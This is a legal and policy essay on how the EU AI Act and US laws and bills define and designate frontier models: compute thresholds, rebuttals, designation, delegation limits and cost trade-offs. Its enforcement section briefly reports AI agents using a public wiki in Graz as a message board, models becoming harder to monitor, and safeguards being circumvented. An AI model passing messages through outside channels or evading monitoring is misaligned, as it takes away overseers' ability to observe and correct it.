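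The structure of Article 51 supports the declaratory reading. Only the second of its two conditions mentions a decision. If a model with high-impact capabilities also needed a decision, the first condition would have no effect of its own. The right to reassessment also supports this reading. It covers designations under Annex XIII but not those under Article 52(1), which makes sense if designations under Article 52(1) only record that a model met the first condition.

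The constitutive reading would also reward companies for concealing their models. The silent company would owe no systemic-risk duties from March to October, while a competitor that reported an identical model would owe them throughout. The European Commission adopts the declaratory reading in its guidelines, which give an unreported model its status from the moment it met the condition.

The best arguments for the opposing view, that designating an unreported model creates its status, come from the wording of Article 52. The Act uses the same verb, "designate", for Annex XIII decisions, which do create a status. It also provides that the Commission "may" designate an unreported model, and this discretion makes more sense if the Commission is deciding whether to give the model a status than if it is recognising one the model already had. The same sentence refers to a model "presenting systemic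 risks", which is closer to the language of Annex XIII designations than to the first condition of Article 51.

Backdating the status of a company that gave no notice is also arguably unfair. A company can submit a rebuttal only with its notice, so nobody has considered this company's arguments. If its status dates back to March, it is liable for earlier failures because of a presumption that might have been wrong.

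For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the declaratory reading is stronger. "May" can mean that the Commission need not pursue every unreported model. The company could have counted the training operations itself, and it stayed silent, so it lost its chance to rebut the presumption. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights should also entitle it to a hearing before the October decision.

The constitutive reading is more persuasive for a small model that matches the best ones, because its provider could not have checked the model's status against a number, only by comparing it with other companies' models. The Commission largely avoids this difficulty by using Article 52(1) only against providers who breached their duty to notify. It does not think such a small model triggers that duty, so it would designate the model under Annex XIII instead, and the status would begin with the decision.

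### Fines for the earlier period

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. On either reading, the Commission can fine the first company for failing to send its notice by January 25. The readings differ on whether it can also fine the company for breaching the systemic-risk duties between March 3 and October 1.

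Suppose attackers steal the model's weights in June and the company tells nobody. The Commission regards such thefts as serious incidents, which providers of systemic-risk models must report. The company broke that rule in June if the October designation is declaratory, but not if it is constitutive, because the rule did not yet apply to it. The maximum fine may be the same either way, but more breaches over a longer period would presumably justify increasing the fine actually imposed.

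The Act exempts many models published under an open-source licence from the usual documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. On the declaratory reading, a provider that relied on the exemption from March onwards was never entitled to it.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. In its guidelines, the Commission warned that it would fine providers who were not fully compliant on that date, but it did not say whether it could punish a breach that began and ended before then. For models on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

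### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a model must exhibit a systemic risk, as well as high-impact capabilities, to count as a systemic-risk model. If the capabilities were enough, every model at the frontier would qualify, even one with near-perfect guardrails that posed no systemic risk. They base this on Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact (for example on public health, security or fundamental rights), and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

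Part of the Act supports the view that a model with high-impact capabilities does not always present systemic risks. Article 52(2) allows the provider of such a model to argue that, "although it meets that requirement", it presents no systemic risks, which would make little sense if capabilities always settled the matter. The European Commission also accepts that this can be true in unusual cases.

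Under Article 51, the Commission can classify a model without first proving a risk. Recital 111 states that a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks, and Article 52 leaves it to the provider to show otherwise. Read together, these provisions make such capabilities sufficient for classification unless the provider establishes an exception, so the definition of systemic risk matters mainly in a rebuttal.

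The Commission also will not exclude a model because of safeguards that the provider has adopted or plans to adopt, since it considers that the underlying risk remains and needs continuous attention. This is sensible, because people can find ways around safeguards, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable's safeguards. But it leaves few arguments for a provider that concedes its model's capabilities. The provider might still argue, for example, that the model cannot spread through the economy because it supplies the model to only two customers and forbids them to build products on it. The guidelines give no example of such an argument succeeding.

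The word "specific" in Article 3(65) causes a separate problem. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations:

- The *type* of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude most of the obvious dangers, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. A frontier model that gives much more help to someone building a biological weapon would qualify.
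- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This could include discrimination and false answers by ordinary text generators.

They would prefer a broad approach like the third but conclude that the second fits the current law best. They object that, under the second, the law ignores serious harm from models behind the frontier, such as image generators that produce sexualised fakes of real people. They would define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and state separately which models must follow the strictest rules.

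Hacker and colleagues also warn of a "moving target problem", in which newer releases could cause an older model to lose its status even though its use and risks have not changed. The procedure makes this less likely than the definition suggests. The compute presumption does not lapse when better models appear, and the Commission judges a rebuttal by the state of the frontier when it received the notice. The problem is more likely with a designation under Annex XIII, where the provider can cite newer models when requesting reassessment.

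### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune a model that another company trained. The Commission treats them as new providers only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

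If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification passes the test, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

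| Original model | Modification | Threshold for the modification | Combined compute | Result under the indicative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25, systemic-risk | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Modifier is not a provider |
| The same model, but the modifier cannot find out or estimate its compute | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown to the modifier | Modifier provides a systemic-risk model |
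| 5 × 10^24, designated under Annex XIII | 2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | Modifier provides a systemic-risk model |
| 8 × 10^24, no systemic-risk status | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Modifier is not a provider |

In the first two rows, the same modification to the same model has opposite results because only one modifier knows the original compute. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject its customers to a stricter threshold.

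In the last row, nobody may have the systemic-risk duties. The modified model has passed 10^25 operations in total, but the modifier is not its provider, and the original company's own model remains below the threshold. The same gap can arise when two companies cooperate in California, but the European one is easier to close. The Commission could find that the modification had changed the model significantly, since the one-third test is only indicative, or it could designate the model under Annex XIII.

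BSA objected that South Korea's draft notice would give modifiers duties they lack the information to perform. The EU rules partly address this problem, because a modifier that becomes a provider need cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. The guidelines do not limit the systemic-risk duties in this way, so a modifier of the first model that used more than 10^25 operations would need to assess a system it did not build. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the test in 2025, and more to do so as companies used more compute for them.

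### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission has had the power to rule on rebuttals and designate models since August 2, 2025. As of early December 2026, no notification, rebuttal, panel alert or designation appears to be public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list appears to be available. Companies that modify a model therefore cannot look up whether the original is a systemic-risk model.

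At least one model very likely qualifies. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold by a factor of about 94. Providers can notify the Commission privately, so the lack of public records does not show that they have failed to notify it.

The scientific panel is still new. A European Commission press release from July 30, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), reported that the panel's 60 members had recently held their first meeting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair.

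Enforcement has moved faster than classification. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. It can also order providers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that evaluations can take place before release.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the office must have had at least a working idea of which companies had such models, whether from notices or its own research.

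Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, most of them not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. On September 7, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after the company's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Four days later, a spokesperson said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Before ordering a recall, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

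*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. None of these steps required a public decision on whether a particular model has systemic-risk status.

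In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) predicted that the compute threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. An office with limited staff needs a simple way to decide which models to examine, and the threshold provides one. The record so far is consistent with this prediction, since there is no public case in which a company has successfully contested the status or the Commission has designated a model below 10^25 FLOP. But this is weak evidence, because rebuttals and decisions on them may be confidential.

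The Commission is better placed than California to find a model that its developer has not reported. Its indicative test for a general-purpose model is only 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It can therefore ask a provider that claims to be just below 10^25 for its compute figures, and fine it for a false or incomplete answer, but checking the answer is harder. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the amount of compute used.

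## Who may move the threshold

An automatic trigger lets a developer work out its legal position without waiting for an official. But whoever can set or change the threshold controls which models the law covers. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations, and three states later adopted the same number. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. Officials therefore keep some discretion, but they exercise it in advance and over every developer at once.

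### One model or all of them

Suppose officials want to exempt Grok-3 from a law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26. If an authority had designated Grok-3, it could withdraw that decision without affecting other models. Under an automatic trigger, officials would have to raise the threshold, for example to 5 × 10^26. That would also exempt every other model below the new threshold, including future ones, while GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, would stay covered.

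Favouring one company is therefore more awkward under a trigger, but still possible, because so few models are known to exceed 10^26 that officials can often tell which companies a new threshold would help.

Changing a threshold also follows a different procedure from designating a model. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the US Supreme Court held that people affected by a general rule have no constitutional right to be heard individually. Instead, federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments. A designated company can argue that officials misjudged its model, but a company covered by a new threshold has to argue that the number itself is unlawful or unreasonable.

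Officials can also change which models the threshold covers without changing the number, by changing which computation developers count. For a developer that repeats its whole forward calculation to save memory, excluding the repeated work has the same effect as raising the threshold by a third. The European Commission introduced this exclusion in non-binding guidelines, although changing the number itself requires a formal legal act.

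A secret threshold is the easiest to move. If officials changed the classified score under Executive Order 14409, outsiders could not tell. Axios also reported a "state-of-the-art" condition, which is undefined, so officials could apply it more widely or narrowly without amending anything.

### Four powers to update

| Law or bill | Who acts | Direction | Speed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Up or down | Usually at least three months after adoption | Parliament or Council can block the change |
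| California SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Up or down | Yearly review, then ordinary legislation | Both houses and the governor |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Public comment, then at least 180 days | Criteria in the bill, enforced by courts |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress decides | Up, down or a different measure | No deadline | A joint resolution |

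Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more companies can cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the frontier. The Act leaves that choice to the Commission, and the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

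The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

California's Department of Technology reviews the threshold each year, but its recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts. The first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, and an ordinary statute passed that year would take effect on January 1, 2028, so they will probably take at least a year to change any developer's status. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027. If California changes its threshold and New York and Illinois do not, developers will have to work with different figures in those states.

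The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary, a federal official, raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending but not lower them. Under section 3(f) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds and must set them at the level best calculated to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

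The bill's criteria do not fit the power it gives the Under Secretary, who must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency but cannot lower the threshold. Those advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, and Anthropic has already released models that advanced the frontier with no more than 10^26 operations. An Under Secretary who concluded that the law should cover such models could only ask Congress to lower the threshold. The restriction does protect small developers from a regulator that wants more companies to supervise, and it makes their position easier to predict.

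The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Energy propose an entirely new definition of the models it covers, but the definition would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a government testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

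According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Senate bill lets lawmakers decide when and how to move the threshold. Like a statute, a joint resolution must pass both houses and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The Secretary's proposal would therefore be little more than informed advice, and the bill has no fast-track procedure for voting on it. If Congress did nothing, the old definition would remain in place, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a new threshold would stand unless Congress passed a law to overturn it.

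Officials may need the power to change what a threshold measures, as well as the number. American export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Of the two federal bills, only the Senate's lets an official propose a different measure.

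### American limits on delegation

Congress has long passed laws that depend on an official's findings to operate. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered unfair. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had made the rule and the president only determined whether the event that triggered it had occurred.

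The Court went further in *J.W. Hampton* (1928). A later tariff law let the president raise or lower duties by up to half to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. The Court allowed this because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

A compute threshold could work the same way. Congress could tell an agency to measure each year how much compute it takes to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and make the threshold follow the result. The agency would have to make technical judgements, but Congress would have chosen the formula. These cases offer less support for a law that lets an official pick any number.

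The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that the doctrine is still weak. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for groups such as rural customers. The statute states no maximum but requires the amount to be "sufficient" for the programmes. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

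The FRONTIER Act's criteria would probably survive because they, too, say what the threshold should include and leave out. The nondelegation doctrine mainly threatens statutes that impose a heavy burden, such as licensing, on whatever models an agency chooses to call "frontier". Even that threat is modest at present. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The Cato Institute essay *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues, however, that no precedent prevents the Court from doing so again.

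How courts interpret statutes is a more immediate problem for agencies. Until the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". The Energy Department defined them as motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better.

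Changes that an agency makes by interpretation are more vulnerable in court after *Loper Bright*, but the ruling has little effect on an express power to change a number, such as the FRONTIER Act's. Section 3 of the July bill does not expressly let an agency decide which operations count towards 10^26, so a rule excluding repeated calculations would last only if judges found it persuasive. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models expected to match those of 2024. If a similar law did not expressly let an agency convert that standard into a yearly compute figure, a developer could challenge each figure in court on the same ground.

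The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The doctrine poses the greatest risk to an agency that changes the measure it uses to decide what the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency define and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. After the agency has used a compute threshold for ten years, developers find a way to train highly capable models with little compute. If the agency then switched to a capability test, a court might say that Congress had never clearly approved such a large extension.

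A power that only raises thresholds largely avoids this objection, because each use of it releases companies from regulation. The Senate bill avoids the objection completely, since Congress would enact every change itself. But neither design allows a quick response to a small, dangerous model.

Even an agency with clear authority may be slow. Rulemaking with public comment takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", but the FRONTIER Act allows no exception to its 180-day delay before a final rule takes effect. A rule that became final on July 1 could not take effect before December 28.

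### The European limit

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU law may let the Commission amend only that law's "non-essential elements", and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices between conflicting interests are essential, so Parliament and the Council must make those choices themselves.

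Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 to keep up with technology should be legally safe, because the AI Act expressly provides for such updates and compute only creates a presumption of advanced capabilities. Turning that presumption into a rule about something other than capabilities would be much riskier. For example, the Commission could hardly use a delegated act to cover every model with 45 million users, however capable the model was, because Parliament and the Council chose to aim the strictest duties at advanced capabilities. A very low threshold might raise the same objection if it covered models that nobody considered advanced.

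Article 51(3) is also oddly worded. It lets the Commission amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the two conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission might claim that it can amend those conditions too, but a company would have a good argument that they are essential, since they determine the regime's purpose.

### The export rule on model weights

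The United States has adopted and abandoned one compute trigger by regulation. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. One aim was to give the government time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread.

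The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they had passed 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Under another exception in the rule, companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners could store weights in most countries without a licence if the facilities were secure enough.

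The licensing rules were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the text of the regulations had not changed. A company that then exported weights without a licence was therefore relying on the press release announcing these steps.

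The text stayed in place for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the old rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights is gone, and adds that companies had spent those months unsure about parts of the rule that repeated earlier guidance.

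The control was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, but officials could hardly have invoked it after publicly disowning it. It also would not have covered ordinary users, because it restricted the export of weights and did not apply to access through apps and programming interfaces.

Automatic triggers do not necessarily last longer than official designations, although supporters can argue that they should, because nobody has to renew them and a new government must go to the trouble of repealing them. An announcement stopped the export rule before companies had to comply, and the reporting trigger in Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. The four American financial designations lasted between 15 and 61 months.

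Who has to agree to end the status seems to matter more. One administration can revoke its predecessor's order or stop enforcing its regulation. The $50 billion threshold for banks was in a statute and lasted almost eight years, until Congress changed it. California's threshold is also in a statute. An Attorney General could decline to sue but could not repeal it, and employees could still rely on the statute's whistleblower protections.

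These are only a few cases, and the export rule was unusual because it also limited sales of advanced chips to much of the world. Those limits brought protests from industry and allied governments, and the control on weights may have fallen because it was in the same rule. The rule's text outlasted the policy, so until November 2026 a new administration could have started enforcing it without writing another rule, whereas an authority that has withdrawn a designation has to make a new one.

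### Models already covered when the line moves

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had become law and the Under Secretary raised its threshold to 5 × 10^26, publishing the final rule on March 1, 2028. The rule could take effect no earlier than August 28. A developer whose only frontier model took 2 × 10^26 operations would still have to perform any duty that fell due in May, and the government could punish it later for failing to. Once the rule took effect, no new duties would arise for that model.

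It is harder to tell whether a new threshold ends a continuing duty, because the bill applies the threshold only to "obligations arising on or after its effective date". If the developer had to start following a safety framework in 2027, that obligation arose before the change and, on a literal reading, might continue. The sponsors probably meant to release the developer, but the wording is unclear.

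In the EU, raising the threshold would not necessarily free any provider from the obligations for systemic-risk models. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It would still be a systemic-risk model if it had them, but the Commission could no longer rely on its compute to establish that. Providers would want the Commission to specify in the delegated act how it will treat models they have already notified, because Article 51(3) does not cover this.

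Lowering a threshold causes the opposite problem, since it can impose duties on companies for models they finished under the old rules. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations without any transitional provisions. A company that had released a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations would immediately become a frontier developer. It would have to start reporting critical safety incidents and, if it was large, have a safety framework ready that day. The old model would probably never need a transparency report, because SB 53 requires one when a developer deploys a *new* frontier model.

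A transition period can soften this. The November export rule, for example, gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A similar period would let an AI developer assess an old model before the developer's duties began. But if the developer had published the weights, it could no longer secure the copies that others had downloaded.

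Some thresholds move without any official decision. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the 2025 export threshold could rise as companies published more advanced open-weight models. Suppose an American company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a foreign competitor then published the weights of a stronger one trained with 3 × 10^26. The American company would no longer need a licence to export its model's weights, because restricting them would achieve little once anyone could download a better model. An unlicensed export made the day before would still have broken the rule.

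This takes the decision away from officials and makes it depend on what competitors do. The American company would have to watch for new releases and judge whether they were more advanced than its own model. If it was unsure, it could ask the bureau for a classification, but that would bring an official decision back into an automatic rule.

A legislature can keep a model's status from changing constantly by fixing it on a particular date. The relative threshold that Kumar and Manning examined works roughly like this, since it applies only to new models. If the law used the release date, a developer could still begin training below the threshold and finish above it, or the reverse, because the largest existing model had changed in the meantime. Using the first day of training would let the developer plan, but the model might be far behind the frontier by the time anyone used it. Either way,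 the model would keep its status long after newer ones had overtaken it, unless the law made the status expire.

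## Weighing delay, error and discretion

Officials who decide each case can be more accurate than a fixed threshold, but they take longer and are less predictable. Economists studied this choice long before anyone proposed regulating AI models. The best-known analysis is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

### When it pays to decide in advance

Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone settles their content. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what was excessive after somebody has driven. A rule takes more work to write, since the legislature has to gather the information before any case arises, but a standard takes more work to apply, since drivers have to guess how a court would rule and the court then has to decide. If a law will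 govern thousands of similar cases, a rule takes less work overall.

Kumar and Manning forecast only about 15 new frontier models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If, for illustration, a precise rule cost 300 units more to write than a vague standard and saved 5 on each model, it would recover the extra cost after 60 models, or about four years. By then the legislature would probably have had to rewrite it. This favours deciding case by case, but the calculation omits the money a clear rule saves developers who consult it and then stay below the threshold.

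If one overlooked model could do enormous damage, even an expensive review is justified, but each month that the model is not covered by the law during that review also carries a serious risk. Delay of this kind matters less in Kaplow's comparison, because a standard applies to conduct from the start. A driver who went too fast in March can be fined for it in June. A designation, by contrast, normally creates duties only from the day of the decision, so those duties do not cover conduct during the review.

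Kaplow also separated the question of when a law's content is set from the question of how complex the law is. Rules often look over- and under-inclusive because critics compare a simple rule with a complex standard. A threshold of 10^26 operations will seem crude compared with an official's assessment of seven criteria, but an automatic trigger could also combine compute with spending, type of training data and other conditions.

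### A comparison with invented numbers

Nobody has reliable estimates of the harm caused by delay and error in regulating frontier models. The figures in this comparison are invented to show which quantities matter most.

In a hypothetical example, developers release 100 models at the start of a year, and 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous model that the law doesn't cover causes an average loss to society of 20 units a month, which is a small chance of disaster averaged over many uneventful months. Each harmless model that the law covers causes a loss of 1 unit a month in needless compliance. Each review adds a loss of 5 units. Every model stays in use for 12 months, and the law prevents all harm from the dangerous models it covers.

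An automatic trigger immediately covers 8 dangerous and 30 harmless models. Under designation, an authority reviews 40 models and, after *m* months, covers 9 dangerous and 2 harmless ones. A third design applies the trigger first and adds the same 40 reviews. After *m* months, the authority exempts 28 of the harmless models and adds one dangerous model that the trigger missed.

| Cost over the year | Trigger | Designation | Trigger, then reviews |
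|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models never covered | 2 × 20 × 12 = 480 | 1 × 20 × 12 = 240 | 1 × 20 × 12 = 240 |
| Dangerous models awaiting a decision | 0 | 9 × 20 × *m* = 180*m* | 1 × 20 × *m* = 20*m* |
| Harmless models that stay covered | 30 × 1 × 12 = 360 | 2 × 1 × (12 − *m*) = 24 − 2*m* | 2 × 1 × 12 = 24 |
| Harmless models covered until a review frees them | 0 | 0 | 28 × 1 × *m* = 28*m* |
| Reviews | 0 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
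| **Total** | **840** | **464 + 178*m*** | **464 + 48*m*** |

Designation costs the same as the trigger when 464 + 178*m* = 840, which gives *m* = 376 / 178, or about 2.1 months. If reviews take longer, the trigger costs less, despite its cruder test. The combination costs less than designation however long the delay, and less than the trigger alone if the delay is shorter than 376 / 48, or about 7.8 months.

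Under the main European platform laws, duties took effect roughly six to eight months after companies reported their figures. With a six-month delay, designation alone would cost 1,532 and the combination 752. With an eight-month delay, the combination would cost 848, slightly more than the trigger alone, because the reviews would come too late to save as much as they cost.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

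| Assumption | Cost of the trigger alone | Designation is cheaper than the trigger if *m* is below | The combination is cheaper than the trigger if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 840 | 2.1 months | 7.8 months |
| Needless coverage costs 0.1 a month | 516 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Needless coverage costs 6 a month | 2,640 | Any delay up to a year | 10.9 |
| An uncovered dangerous model costs 100 a month | 2,760 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
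| Models stay in use for six months | 420 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reviews find only the 8 dangerous models that the trigger finds | 840 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The choice between a trigger and designation depends heavily on the cost of needless coverage. A duty to publish a short report might cost a developer very little, and then designation has to be very fast to compete with a trigger. A duty to wait for approval before release could cost far more. If needless coverage costs 6 per model per month, designation beats even the combination, because covering 30 harmless models during the reviews costs 180 a month, while covering 8 dangerous ones prevents only 160 a month in harm.

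Assuming greater harm from dangerous models favors the trigger less than one might expect, because it also increases the value of finding the one dangerous model that designation catches and the trigger misses. However high the harm, designation remains the better option if it takes less than about 1.3 months. At that delay, nine models awaiting designation do as much damage as one model left uncovered for twelve months.

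That advantage depends on a generous assumption about the authority. The trigger flags 38 models, which leaves the authority only two reviews for the other 62, and the comparison assumes that one of those two reviews finds a dangerous model. The authority would be unlikely to find one without a tip from a researcher or an intelligence agency. The comparison also favors the trigger by assuming that developers count honestly. If the developer of one dangerous model conceals it all year, the cost of the trigger rises by 240.

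Speed and accuracy also affect each other. Suppose a hurried review takes one month but covers only 8 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones, while a careful one takes four months and reaches the original result. With designation alone, the hurried review costs 895 and the careful one 1,176. If a trigger already covers the 8 dangerous models, the hurried review costs 765 and the careful one 656. An authority can therefore take more time for hearings and written reasons when a trigger already covers the most likely dangers.

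### Notice, equal treatment and political favour

The comparison treats a month of needless compliance as equally bad whether the cause is a published rule or an official who dislikes the company. Most people would object more if the official caused it.

A developer that knows the threshold can decide whether to cross it before ordering chips. Executive Order 14409 does not give developers that notice. In the Foundation for American Innovation essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), former White House staffer Dean Ball complains that nobody knows what a company must do to get a model cleared for release, and that even the administration did not seem to know.

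Automatic triggers give better notice than official designation, but changes in training methods can make it unclear whether a model meets even a numerical threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise the case of a model that keeps learning after release, so running it also trains it. They also ask whether a model should count as covered if an earlier covered model discovered the architecture that made it so cheap to train. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently.

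Equal treatment depends on whether the law compares models by compute or by capabilities. A trigger applies the same rules to models with the same compute, but Maldonado observes that models with identical capabilities may then face different rules. An authority can compare capabilities directly, but developers can check that it has done so fairly only if it gives reasons and also looks at their competitors' models.

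Writers with different politics worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other. In another of its hypotheticals, the president blocks one company's model but clears a model from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. From the free-market side, the James Madison Institute worried in May 2026 that the government might hold models hostage for political concessions. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that officials could use a system for screening out foreign adversaries to press developers over lawful content.

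Capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation, can happen without a vindictive official. Just Security points out that the order tells agencies to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and mentions no other outside group. Leading companies confident of their access may prefer this to legislation because they can influence how officials use their discretion. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. ICLE's scholar says that if each new model increases cyber risk only slightly, case-by-case review may mainly create a bottleneck that only the richest incumbents can get through.

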